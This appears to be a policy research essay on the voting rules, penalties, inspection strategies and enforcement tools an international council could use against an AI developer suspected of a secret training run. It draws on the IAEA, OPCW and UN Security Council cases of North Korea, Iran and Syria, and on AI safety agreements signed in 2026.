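Suppose the council detects half of all breaches and the penalty is three times the gain. With the earlier pass rates for honest members, a four-vote rule punishes 96.7% of detected breaches. The expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.967 × 3 = 1.45 times the gain, so A is better off complying. Under unanimity, the pass rate is 21% and the expected penalty is only 0.32 times the gain, so A is better off cheating, although the monitoring and the penalty are the same.

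| Votes required | Expected penalty, if S is three times the gain | Smallest penalty that deters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 1.45 × gain | 2.1 × gain |
| 5 of 7 | 1.28 × gain | 2.3 × gain |
| 6 of 7 | 0.87 × gain | 3.5 × gain |
| 7 of 7 | 0.32 × gain | 9.5 × gain |

A single reliable ally can change A's decision. If government 1 always votes to clear A, the five-vote rule catches 66% of breaches, and the expected penalty falls to 0.98 times the gain from a breach.

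A larger penalty can in theory make up for a low pass rate, but 9.5 times the gain may be more than A owns, and if A expects to dominate the AI industry, no fine will be large enough to deter it. Weak detection can also push the required penalty too high. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) derives the penalty needed to stop an operator from misreporting its risks. That penalty can be larger for a moderate gain that is very hard to detect than for a big gain that is easy to detect, and when detection becomes rare enough, a financial bond can't cover the remaining risk. If A used sites so small that the council had only a 5% chance of detecting them, even the four-vote rule would need a penalty of about 21 times the gain.

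### Penalties that honest developers will accept

Large penalties also frighten developers that intend to comply. Let *c* be the chance that a cheating member suffers the sanction (d × v above), *f* the chance that a complying member suffers it by mistake, and *B* the value of membership to a complying developer. Complying is then worth B − f × S, cheating is worth B + G − c × S, and staying outside is worth nothing. A developer joins and complies only if the penalty lies in the range

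G / (c − f) < S < B / f.

Wrongful sanctions tighten both limits. They make membership less attractive to honest developers, and they weaken deterrence because a developer that may be penalized even if it complies has less to lose by cheating.

Suppose membership is worth half as much as the gain from cheating, and the council still detects half of all breaches. The penalties below are multiples of that gain.

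| Situation | Smallest penalty that deters | Largest penalty an honest developer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Four votes, honest members, 10% of innocent developers accused | 2.1 | 150 |
| Five votes, rivals always vote against A, 10% accused | 2.2 | 10 |
| Five votes, rivals always vote against A, 50% accused | 4.0 | 2.0 |

With honest members, the range of workable penalties is so wide that wrongful sanctions hardly affect the decision to join, though a company that couldn't survive exclusion might worry about even a tiny risk of it. In the last row, no penalty works, because any penalty large enough to deter cheating would also keep honest developers out. The council would have to reduce false accusations or take away the rivals' votes.

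### What a vote does to a pause agreement

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) analyses a pause in AI development between two countries, either of which could secretly continue. In its example, each country gets 2.5 from cooperation, 3.2 from cheating without a response and 1.0 from an open race. A country that cheats therefore gains 0.7 if the other doesn't respond, and loses 1.5 if the other finds out in time and resumes development. To deter cheating, the other country must respond in time in at least 32% of cases, or 0.7 / (0.7 + 1.5).

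In this model, the injured country can respond without anyone's approval. If it first needed a unanimous vote, and such votes passed 21% of the time, even perfect monitoring wouldn't deter cheating.

Slow voting also makes a pause harder to sustain. The leading country must respond to a breakout before the other country catches up, and catching up gets faster because computing power keeps growing during the pause. It takes 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two years. Faster catch-up requires more intensive monitoring, and eventually the burden of monitoring outweighs the benefits of cooperation. In Gan's example, this happens once catching up takes less than 6.9 months, so the countries can sustain the pause for 18.9 months, assuming an immediate response. If a council needed two months to vote, Gan's catch-up times suggest the pause would be sustainable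 for only about 11 months. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the dates aren't forecasts, but the direction of the effect seems robust.

### Why inspections leave some cheating

The detection rate can also change, because the council chooses how often to inspect. If it inspected all the time, A would comply, and the council would be tempted to stop inspecting to save the expense. But once it stopped, A would cheat. Game theorists call this an *inspection game*. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the field, which began with arms control in the 1960s.

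In equilibrium, the violator and the inspector both act unpredictably, because neither can settle on a single choice. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) gives a simple derivation of how often each acts. The violator cheats just often enough to make inspecting barely worthwhile, so the cheating rate is the cost of an inspection divided by the value of catching a breach. The inspector inspects just often enough to make cheating barely worthwhile, so the inspection rate is the gain from cheating divided by the penalty.

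If an inspection lowers the council's payoff by 0.45 and catching a breach raises it by 9, A cheats 5% of the time. With a penalty of three times A's gain from cheating, the council inspects a third of the time. Doubling the penalty lets the council inspect half as often but doesn't reduce cheating.

Stricter voting rules raise the cheating rate, because an inspection that uncovers a breach is worth less to the council if members may then fail to act on it. Dividing 5% by the pass rate gives a cheating rate of 5.2% under the four-vote rule and 8.7% under the six-vote rule. Under unanimity, the pass rate is 21%, so a penalty of three times the gain wouldn't deter A even if inspectors came every time, and A always cheats. With a penalty of ten times the gain, A would cheat 24% of the time.

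People seem to respond to penalties more than this theory implies. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) cites laboratory experiments in which higher penalties led to fewer inspections, as predicted, but also reduced offending by more than the equilibrium predicts. Ishikawa and Fontanari likewise found that high penalties can eliminate crime in simulated finite populations. But their simulated citizens imitate more successful neighbours, which is a poor description of how five AI companies with legal advice would make decisions.

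The council can deter cheating better by committing to an inspection strategy in advance. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, shows that when inspections sometimes raise false alarms, full compliance isn't an equilibrium unless the inspector commits first. If the inspector credibly announces its strategy beforehand, compliance becomes the inspected party's best response. Under the four-vote rule, the council could commit to inspecting each developer in a randomly chosen 35% of periods, just enough to make the expected penalty exceed the gain from cheating. Nearly every inspection would then find nothing, so members would be tempted to inspect less often unless the agreement fixed the rate.

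The inspections must also stay unpredictable. Avenhaus applied the model to ticket checks on Munich's public transport. The frequency of checks roughly matched the theory, but the fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors, partly because habitual fare-dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone.

### Why outvoted members might refuse to comply

The deterrence condition assumes that a sanction follows once the motion passes, but the governments and suppliers that must carry it out may have voted against the motion. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, working paper 2003, journal article 2006) examines which voting rule is best when no outside power can force members to obey.

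In the model, members vote repeatedly on joint actions that work only if everybody takes part. Each member privately knows whether it would gain or lose from the action. Suppose a group has seven members, and each supporter gains 0.5 while each opponent loses 1. If a court could enforce decisions, the best rule would require five votes, because five supporters gain 2.5 in total and two opponents lose 2. With only four supporters, the gains would be 2 and the losses 3.

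Without a court, an opponent can save 1 by refusing to take part. The others then stop cooperating with it, so it complies only if

loss from complying now ≤ value of future cooperation.

If each member supports a given action 90% of the time, the five-vote rule is worth an average of 0.35 per member per decision. A member that opposes an action will still comply if it values each decision at least 74% as much as the one before, which makes all future decisions together worth about 2.8 immediate ones. If members are less patient than that, the best rule they can sustain is unanimity, which is worth only 0.24 per decision but needs no enforcement.

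A compromise between the ideal majority and unanimity doesn't help. Under a six-vote rule, the one opponent still saves 1 by refusing, while cooperation is worth slightly less than under the five-vote rule, so refusing is even more tempting. Maggi and Morelli prove that in their model such a compromise is never the best choice.

They also find that majority rule is easier to sustain in organisations that make decisions often, which contradicts Buchanan and Tullock's advice that distrustful groups should decide fewer things together. An outvoted member would have more to lose in a council that approves training runs every month than in one that meets only when someone accuses a developer. Where members are only moderately patient, the model supports unanimity for high-stakes issues and majority rule for technical ones. That would mean unanimity for exclusion and a majority for routine inspections.

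### What changes if a few governments control the chips?

American companies design most advanced AI chips, a Taiwanese company manufactures most of them, and a Dutch company makes the machines that print their finest circuits. The American, Taiwanese and Dutch governments could enforce a decision against almost any other member, so the assumption that nobody can compel members is false for most of them. A majority rule could therefore work against developers even if they expected little from future cooperation.

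But nobody could easily compel the supplier governments themselves. Maggi and Morelli assume that members are alike and don't know which side of future disputes they will be on. Neither assumption fits supplier governments, which would lose less than other members from a breakdown and would know in advance which companies they wanted to protect. Maggi and Morelli suggest, without proving it, that when some members would lose less, the best sustainable rule may give those members a veto.

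The model's requirement that every member take part also fits the council poorly. If one government can stop A's chip deliveries, the others don't need to act. Maggi and Morelli consider actions by a "coalition of the willing", but mostly assume that members who stay out receive no benefit. Stopping a dangerous training run protects everyone, including members that contributed nothing, so the temptation to leave the work to others is stronger in the council than in their model.

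The model's weakest assumption may be that cooperation continues indefinitely. A government that expects its own developer to gain a decisive lead within a year has little reason to care about the council's later decisions. Under the model, unanimity is then the better rule, but a council that requires unanimity would probably fail to stop that developer. The model also deals with conflicting interests, not uncertain facts, so it applies better to votes on sanctions than to findings of a breach.

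### Who pays for a sanction?

Suppose each of the seven members gains 1 if A is cut off from new chips, and government 2, which controls the supply, loses 3 by cutting A off. The gains total 7, but government 2 ends up 2 worse off if it acts, so it may refuse. If members carry out only half of the sanctions they approve, the expected penalty under the four-vote rule falls from 1.45 times A's gain from cheating to 0.73 times, so A can expect to benefit from cheating.

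The other six could each pay government 2 compensation of 0.4, which would leave everyone better off. Maggi and Morelli find that such payments help to sustain majority rule, but are not enough when members care little about the future, because the supporters may also refuse to pay. Compensation also gives supporters a reason to withhold their support until they are paid.

Experiments suggest that the cost of enforcement is a serious obstacle. McEvoy (2008) reports that when members of a group could break their commitments and had to pay for enforcement themselves, the group produced less of the shared benefit. More members had to join before an agreement was worthwhile, and many of those who joined didn't comply. Results improved significantly when an agreement could form only if everyone joined.

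A penalty can also be too dangerous to carry out. The punishment in Gan's model is a return to racing. In the main example, the injured country recovers 1.2 by resuming development and loses 0.8 through spending and added risk. If the chance that a race ends in catastrophe were 60% instead of 40%, the country would recover only 0.8 and lose 1.0, so it would do better to stay paused. The threat to resume racing therefore becomes less credible as the race becomes more dangerous.

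### Can the agreement settle the penalty in advance?

**Automatic penalties** remove the need for a second vote after a finding. *Enforcing the Kyoto Protocol* (2007) describes an Enforcement Branch that could penalize countries that missed their obligations under the climate treaty. A country that exceeded its emissions limit had to make up the excess, plus 30%, in the next period. But the violator had to carry out this penalty itself, and it could leave the treaty instead. Canada announced its withdrawal in December 2011, when its emissions were far above its target. An automatic penalty for A would be similarly weak if it depended on A's continued membership.

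**Deposits** are stronger because the council already controls the money. A would pay an independent holder when it joined and lose the deposit if the council found a breach, so no member would have to pay to enforce the decision. If a breach were worth $1 billion to A, the five-vote rule would need a deposit of about $2.3 billion and unanimity about $9.5 billion. Forfeited money shouldn't go to the voters, because they would then profit from finding a breach.

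*Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2013) tested refundable deposits in the laboratory. The deposits worked almost perfectly when an agreement required everyone to join, but they worked much less well, and were sometimes disruptive, when it required only some to join. An AI agreement that leaves out a major developer would resemble the less successful case.

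Deposits have further problems when the stakes are very high. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers them as a way for the United States to make its promises about powerful AI credible. If the holder returns the money on a set date, the country can wait until then to break its promise. Any politically feasible sum may be small compared with what powerful AI is worth, and a country with such AI might be able to steal the deposit back. The paper suggests that a country could leave an asset in escrow indefinitely if it could still use the asset for legitimate purposes. A could do this by keeping some of its chips in a data centre whose neutral operator would switch them off after a finding.

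**Suppliers** could agree beforehand to stop deliveries to any developer that the council finds in breach. A government could make this a condition of their export licences, so that a supplier with doubts about the case couldn't reopen the decision. The penalty would be large. If rivals' computing power doubled every six months, as Gan assumes for the industry, a developer that received no new chips for a year would fall to a quarter of its former size relative to its rivals. Stopping deliveries might cost the supplier little as long as chips were scarce, since other customers would buy the developer's share.

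Devices built into the chips could enforce some limits without waiting for a supplier to act. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that the most stable agreement gives the first defector the smallest advantage. If members could verify compliance almost in real time, a defector might have only hours to do something decisive before the others responded. Chips outside the system would still escape these limits, and members would have to agree on who could change the devices' instructions.

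Supply agreements could also make exclusion a real punishment. If only members could buy advanced chips, membership would be worth more to honest developers, and losing it would hurt violators. The council could then impose larger penalties without driving honest developers away, as long as the supplier governments refused to sell to A after its exclusion.

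## What happened when real bodies voted on secret breaches?

Nobody has voted on a secret breach by an AI developer. The closest precedents involve governments that secretly worked on nuclear or chemical weapons after promising not to. For North Korea, Iran and Syria, one body decided whether the government had broken its promise, and the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions, decided how to respond.

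The 35-member board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, makes findings of "non-compliance" by a simple majority of votes cast, ignoring abstentions. Members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) decide by a two-thirds majority. The UN Security Council needs nine of fifteen votes, and any of its five permanent members can veto.

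### North Korea

North Korea's inspection agreement took effect in April 1992. The government declared that it had separated plutonium, a material used in bombs, only once, in 1990. Plutonium produces americium as it ages, so a sample shows roughly when it was separated. The inspectors' samples pointed to several occasions. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* says inspectors then asked to see two sites that seemed to store nuclear waste. North Korea refused, saying they were military buildings.

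The United States showed the board its satellite pictures of the sites, and on 25 February 1993 the board backed the inspectors' demand. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The board found the country in non-compliance on 1 April, with China and Libya voting against, as The Independent reported. On 11 May the UN Security Council (1993) voted 13 to 0, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to call on North Korea to comply, but it imposed no penalty.

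No member cast a veto in 1993, but the possibility of one probably weakened the resolution. Any draft with sanctions would have needed the consent of China, which had just voted against the finding. Counting vetoes therefore understates the effect of veto power, because governments rarely propose measures they expect to lose.

North Korea responded by refusing routine inspections as well, according to a resolution of the IAEA's members later that year. A 1994 deal with the United States did more than the votes had, freezing North Korea's plutonium production for eight years in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, another route to a bomb. North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty. That February, the IAEA's director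 general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the board that the country had been in "chronic non-compliance" since 1993, according to a statement published by the Acronym Institute. The board reported North Korea to the Security Council again, which again imposed no penalties.

North Korea tested a nuclear bomb on 9 October 2006, and the UN Security Council unanimously imposed sanctions five days later. The test had left no doubt about the breach, but by then it was too late to prevent it.

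In 2009 the Council added a panel of eight experts to track how North Korea evaded the sanctions (Arms Control Association, *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*). The panel's mandate had to be renewed about once a year, so the panel ended when Russia vetoed its renewal on 28 March 2024. Thirteen members had voted to renew it, and China abstained. Lederer (2024), writing for the Associated Press, notes that the sanctions themselves stayed in force. They had no end date, so Russia could have removed them only through a new resolution, which the other permanent members could have vetoed.

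Russia also had a direct stake in the vote. In a statement published by the Permanent Mission of Japan to the UN (2024), the United States, France, Japan, South Korea and Britain accused Russia of trying to silence investigations into its purchases of North Korean weapons. In October 2024 eleven governments set up their own monitoring team. Russia can't veto it, but it has no UN mandate. North Korea was still enlarging its enrichment plant at Yongbyon in the autumn of 2026, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Tổng giám đốc IAEA nói gì về hoạt động làm giàu urani*.

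### Iran

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Construction alone wasn't clearly a breach, since Iran's agreement at the time required it to report a new plant only about six months before nuclear material arrived. But inspectors later found that Iran had for years concealed imported uranium and enrichment experiments.

Britain, France and Germany persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment in late 2003, and the board held back its finding while they negotiated. Iran restarted part of the work in August 2005. On 24 September the board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with Venezuela against and twelve members abstaining, including Russia and China. On 4 February 2006 the board voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. This time Russia and China voted in favour.

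The UN Security Council ordered Iran in July 2006 to stop enriching uranium. Iran didn't, and on 23 December the Council voted unanimously for sanctions, though only after Russia had obtained an exemption for the reactor it was building for Iran at Bushehr. Enrichment then sped up, and Iran went from a few hundred centrifuges (the machines used for enrichment) at the end of 2006 to about 19,000 by 2013. It accepted limits in an interim deal that year and in the 2015 agreement, mainly in return for relief from sanctions. The UN's sanctions may therefore have helped in the end, although American and European measures against Iran's oil exports probably hurt it more.

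The IAEA board's next finding took longer. It stemmed from an inquiry that began in 2018 into uranium found at sites Iran had never declared, according to the Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran*. Western officials suspect the uranium traces come from a weapons programme that ended in 2003. On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions (UN Geneva, 2025).

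Iran said the same day that it would build another enrichment plant "in a secure location", according to Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025). Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, the United States joined later that month, and Iran stopped giving inspectors access to the bombed sites. It is impossible to tell how Iran would have treated the inspectors after the vote alone.

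In September 2025 the older UN sanctions returned through the snapback, which Russia and China couldn't veto. The board passed another resolution that November, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iran responded by cancelling an arrangement for resuming inspections. Reporting the breach to the Security Council required a further resolution, according to The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*. It passed on 9 September 2026, fifteen months after the finding, with 23 votes in favour, three against and eight abstentions. The remaining member couldn't vote because it was behind on its payments, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). Iran's ambassador called the resolution a "political tool" and said that continuing attacks made safe inspections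 impossible.

Few people expected the Council to respond. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Gulf News' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*. Eight days later Russia and China vetoed a resolution to renew the mandate of an expert panel on the Iran sanctions, with 11 votes in favour and two abstentions, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*. The snapback had protected the sanctions from a veto, but renewing the panel that was supposed to monitor them still required an ordinary vote. Any AI agreement that copies the snapback should protect both the sanctions and their monitors from a veto.

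Russia and China couldn't stop the UN Security Council from discussing Iran, because vetoes don't apply to procedural questions. They opposed the agenda for a meeting on 27 October and lost by 11 votes to 2, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). Three weeks later, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said Iran had still not accounted for its declared nuclear material (JNS, *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material*, 2026).

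### Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to destroy, but secretly kept some weapons. Reports of chlorine attacks began within months.

The chemical attacks in Syria were widely known, but the Syrian government denied responsibility. At first, OPCW inspectors had authority to establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but not who had used it. In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously created a joint UN–OPCW investigation to name the perpetrators. A year later, the investigation blamed the Syrian government for two chlorine attacks.

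On 28 February 2017, nine Council members voted to impose sanctions for these attacks. Russia, China and Bolivia voted against, so the draft failed. That autumn Russia also vetoed three attempts to extend the investigation, on 24 October (11 votes in favour), 16 November (11) and 17 November (12). Between the October and November vetoes, the investigators also blamed Syria for a sarin attack that killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun.

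The investigation ended, but Russia had no veto in the OPCW. In June 2018 the convention's members voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW's own staff identify perpetrators. A new OPCW team reported in April 2020 that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks on the village of Latamenah in March 2017. The Executive Council adopted the finding on 9 July by 29 votes to 3, with nine abstentions, and gave Syria 90 days to declare its weapons. The Arms Control Association's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* reports that Syria had met none of the Council's demands by October.

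On 21 April 2021 the full membership suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office. DW's *Syria stripped of voting rights by chemical weapons watchdog* gives the result as 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions. No member had received this penalty before.

The suspension can't have stopped the attacks that investigators blamed on Syria, because those attacks dated from 2018 or earlier. It didn't make Syria give up its hidden weapons either. In November 2023 the OPCW (2023) concluded that Syria was still in breach and asked members to restrict chemical exports to it. Syria's policy changed only after Assad fell in December 2024. His successors let inspectors see what he had concealed, and the Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, DW reported.

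### How long did each step take?

The table counts votes in the order for, against, abstaining. The times in brackets run from the previous step.

| Secret activity | Came to light | Finding | First sanction afterwards | What happened to the activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea: undeclared plutonium | Mid-1992 | IAEA board, 1 April 1993 (about 9 months) | Security Council, 14 October 2006, 15–0–0 (13½ years) | The 1994 deal froze it until 2002; bomb test in 2006 |
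| Iran: undeclared enrichment work | August 2002 | IAEA board, 24 September 2005, 22–1–12 (3 years, 1 month) | Security Council, 23 December 2006, 15–0–0 (15 months) | Enrichment grew until the 2013 deal |
| Iran: uranium traces at undeclared sites | 2018 | IAEA board, 12 June 2025, 19–3–11 (about 7 years) | Old UN sanctions returned without approval by vote, 27 September 2025 (3½ months) | Main questions unresolved; no access to bombed sites |
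| Syria: attacks on Latamenah | March 2017 | OPCW Executive Council, 9 July 2020, 29–3–9 (3 years, 3 months) | OPCW members, 21 April 2021, 87–15–34 (9 months) | Hidden weapons remained until after Assad's fall |

Voting explains only part of these delays. In Iran's earlier case, the board waited mostly because European governments preferred to negotiate. In the later inquiry, inspectors' questions went unanswered for most of the seven years. The Syrian case would look slower if measured from April 2014, the date of the first attack that investigators attributed to the government, because the suspension came seven years later.

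In Syria, though, the vetoes probably did cause a delay. The joint investigation closed in November 2017, and its replacement published its first report in April 2020, so for nearly two and a half years no investigators working for the Security Council or the OPCW named a perpetrator. During that period, a separate UN commission, which reports to the Human Rights Council, did blame government forces for chlorine attacks.

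The findings did not stop the activity in any of the three countries. North Korea and Iran both reduced their cooperation after votes against them, so members may know less after a finding than before it. A council that expects developer A to expel its inspectors should collect the evidence it needs for a sanction before it announces a finding. The findings did give governments a public basis for negotiating and for sanctions outside the UN, and the later deals might have been harder to reach without that basis.

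### How much did the abstentions matter?

In the 2021 vote on Syria, 87 countries voted in favour, which was 85% of the 102 votes cast but only 64% of the 136 countries that took part. If abstentions had counted towards the total, the motion would have needed 91 votes for a two-thirds majority, and Syria would have kept its rights. The Executive Council requires votes from two thirds of all 41 members, so abstaining has the same effect as voting against. Its July 2020 decision needed 28 votes and received 29.

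A stricter rule would also have changed the outcome of three of the IAEA board's four main votes on Iran. If passage had required two thirds of all 35 members, or 24 votes, only the referral of February 2006 would have passed. The findings against Iran in 2005 and 2025 would have failed, and the 2026 referral would have fallen one vote short.

Such a requirement may not be more careful. In the example council, a vote of four to one with two abstentions has the same lead as a vote of five to two, and it implies the same 77% chance of guilt if the abstainers have no evidence. A rule that demands five votes out of seven would dismiss the four-to-one case. But diplomats often abstain to avoid offending either side, and then the abstention may hide a view that the others need to hear. The council could ask abstaining members whether they lack evidence or have other reasons, though nobody could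 check the answer.

### Was it the voting rule or the great powers?

An alternative explanation is that Russia and China decided these outcomes, and the voting rules hardly mattered. The strongest evidence is that the outcomes changed while the rules stayed the same. In 2006 the IAEA board referred Iran to the Security Council, and sanctions followed within eleven months. In 2026 the board referred Iran again, and nobody expected sanctions. Russia and China could veto sanctions both times, but they voted for the first referral and against the second.

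Russia repeatedly accepted the North Korea panel before vetoing its renewal in 2024. Lederer connects the change with Russia's growing hostility to the West since the war in Ukraine began. The UN Security Council's permanent members could agree when they wanted to, as they did when the Council unanimously imposed sanctions in October and December 2006.

However, interests can't explain why the same government won in one body and lost in another. Russia opposed action against Syria in both the Security Council and the OPCW. In the Council, it used its veto to end the investigation in 2017, even though 11 or 12 of the 15 members voted against Russia. In the OPCW, it lost by 82 to 24 and then by 87 to 15. The six vetoed drafts described here (one on sanctions against Syria, three on the Syrian investigation, and one each on the North Korean and Iranian panels) all received at least the nine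 votes needed to pass, so they would have passed without the veto. Some members may have voted yes only because they knew the draft would fail, but probably not enough to change most of these results.

So a great power's interests determined whether it objected, and the voting rule determined whether its objection was enough to block a draft. Outvoting it might not have made the draft effective, however. Sanctions on North Korea in 1993 would have depended on China, its neighbour and the only country with much influence over it, and China could have kept its border open even if it had lost the vote. An investigation needs less cooperation from the members that opposed it. If Russia had been outvoted, the Syrian investigators and the North Korean panel could have continued to publish reports without its approval. This is another reason for members to give up the veto over investigations first.

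Governments may have accepted majority votes in the IAEA and the OPCW because those bodies can do so little on their own. Taking away Syria's vote in the OPCW did almost no harm to its allies. If the IAEA board could cut off a country's trade by simple majority, Russia, China and the United States might never have accepted its rules. The record of these weak bodies is therefore a poor guide to whether governments would accept a majority-vote body with the power to halt developer A, or how that body would behave.

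### What three cases can't prove

These are among the best-known disputes, and in each the accused government resisted. The IAEA board also found Romania in non-compliance in 1992 and Libya in 2004, but Romania's new government had itself exposed its predecessor's secret work, Libya had already agreed to give up its weapons programme, and neither case needed sanctions. Considering only the cases where governments resisted makes findings of non-compliance look less useful than they are. The record also leaves out every breach that nobody discovered, so it can't show how often any voting rule misses one.

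The three cases also aren't independent tests, because largely the same Western governments brought the accusations, and Russia, China or both protected the accused at some point in each case. A council of companies and governments with different alliances might behave quite differently. None of the bodies used anything like a provisional halt, so the cases provide no evidence on whether four votes out of seven is the right threshold for one.

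Most importantly, the accused governments almost certainly did break their commitments in the North Korean case, the Syrian case and the earlier Iranian case. If a study includes only guilty parties, every obstacle to action looks like a defect. Iraq shows that such obstacles can be useful. In March 2003 the United States, Britain and Spain abandoned a draft Security Council resolution that would have cleared the way for an invasion, because France threatened a veto and the draft may not have had the nine votes it needed. The United States and Britain invaded regardless, and found no stockpiles of the chemical and biological weapons they had cited. The Council's rules kept it from approving an action based on a false accusation, although they didn't prevent the invasion.

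### Are companies easier to stop than states?

Unlike North Korea, a company is subject to a government. Nobody could send police into North Korea's waste stores, but government 1 could get a court order to enter A's data centres and prosecute managers who refused entry. A can leave a voluntary agreement about as easily as North Korea left its treaty, but it remains subject to the law of every country where it has staff and buildings. It also depends on outside suppliers for chips and on customers for money. North Korea had been fairly isolated for decades, so the threat of losing trade put less pressure on it.

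A's employees can talk to journalists or resign and join a competitor, which few North Korean scientists could do, so more breaches should come to light, and earlier. But a mistaken sanction can bankrupt a company, whereas Syria survived losing its vote. The loss from a wrongful action (W) may therefore be higher for a small developer than for a state, and the evidence threshold may be higher too.

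Companies can also move faster than weapons programmes. In Syria's case, members took 286 days after a finding to approve a sanction by vote, the shortest such wait. A forbidden run on 20,000 of A's chips would take 50 days, so A could complete five in that time. A council as slow as these bodies would mostly punish breaches that had already finished, even if its members agreed about everything.

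All these advantages depend on government 1 wanting to use its powers. If it sees A as important to its economy or army, it can refuse to search A's offices and tell the council that its own inquiry found nothing. The other members would then have to decide whether acting against A was worth a dispute with government 1.

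## How would today's AI agreements and proposals decide?

The AI agreements that governments and companies signed in 2026 mostly have no rule for deciding whether someone broke them. Researchers have proposed stricter arrangements, some of which include such a rule. We can compare the agreements and proposals by asking who could act on the accusation against developer A, by what vote and how fast. Suppose that A is American and has signed every text open to it. Published accounts of those texts mention no limit on the size of a training run, so A's secret run would break only the example agreement. But the procedures in those texts may still show how such a charge would be handled.

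### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors its own models for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator checks it independently. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

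*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord creates no common, government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

A's former employee could take her report to the internal team, the auditor or the directors. If she took it to a rival or a government instead, neither could open a case under the accord. Only A's own directors would vote, so no member except the accused would take part in the decision.

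Directors who wanted to stop a run could perhaps do so within a day. The auditor is a weaker safeguard because A pays for it. Suppose the auditor is right 80% of the time when it judges freely, but in half of all cases it clears A regardless of the evidence. It would then criticise a guilty A 40% of the time and an innocent A 10% of the time. A critical report would still multiply the odds of guilt by four, as an unbiased member's vote does, but a clean report would reduce them by only a third. After the former employee's report, a clean audit would lower the probability of guilt from 34% to 26%, which is still enough for a provisional halt.

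Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force overseeing the accord adopted its charter in October. On 3 December it agreed on dates with the companies. CNA (2026) reports that the companies promised to set up the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the directors' committee review compliance by 31 January as well.

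LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* calls these deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". Either way, the task force has no known power to halt A. But the signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the accord's steps into law, and a regulator could then make the decision instead of A's directors.

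### The Paris and Dumfries House texts

On 9 November, France announced a second agreement, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*. The governments of France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed it, as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, according to Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). Global News reports that Japan also endorsed it. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but the United States isn't on Arab48's list of signatories.

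The most useful part for A's case is a promise to share warnings about serious incidents. If the former employee went to a signatory government, that government could alert the others, and they could check whether their reports came from the same source. However, the promise mainly concerns cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems, so it may not cover a secret training run that goes smoothly.

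Developers also promised mechanisms for shutting down their models (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). But A would control its own mechanism. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French announcement also included no timetable or system of sanctions. The French safety group CeSIA said the text lacked enforcement power. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to its contents but that it would never work without regulators to follow up.

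The Dumfries House Principles of 4 December are looser still. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that works on relations with the United States, drafted them after King Charles III brought AI leaders together in Scotland. LaCasse lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. One of the ten principles calls for rigorous testing of capabilities that could cause serious or irreversible harm, and another says that those with power must be accountable. But ABC Color's *Carlos III reúne a líderes de la IA al publicarse diez principios* (2026) explains that the document isn't meant to prescribe a system of regulation. If a rival accused A of violating a principle and A denied it, nobody would be responsible for settling the dispute.

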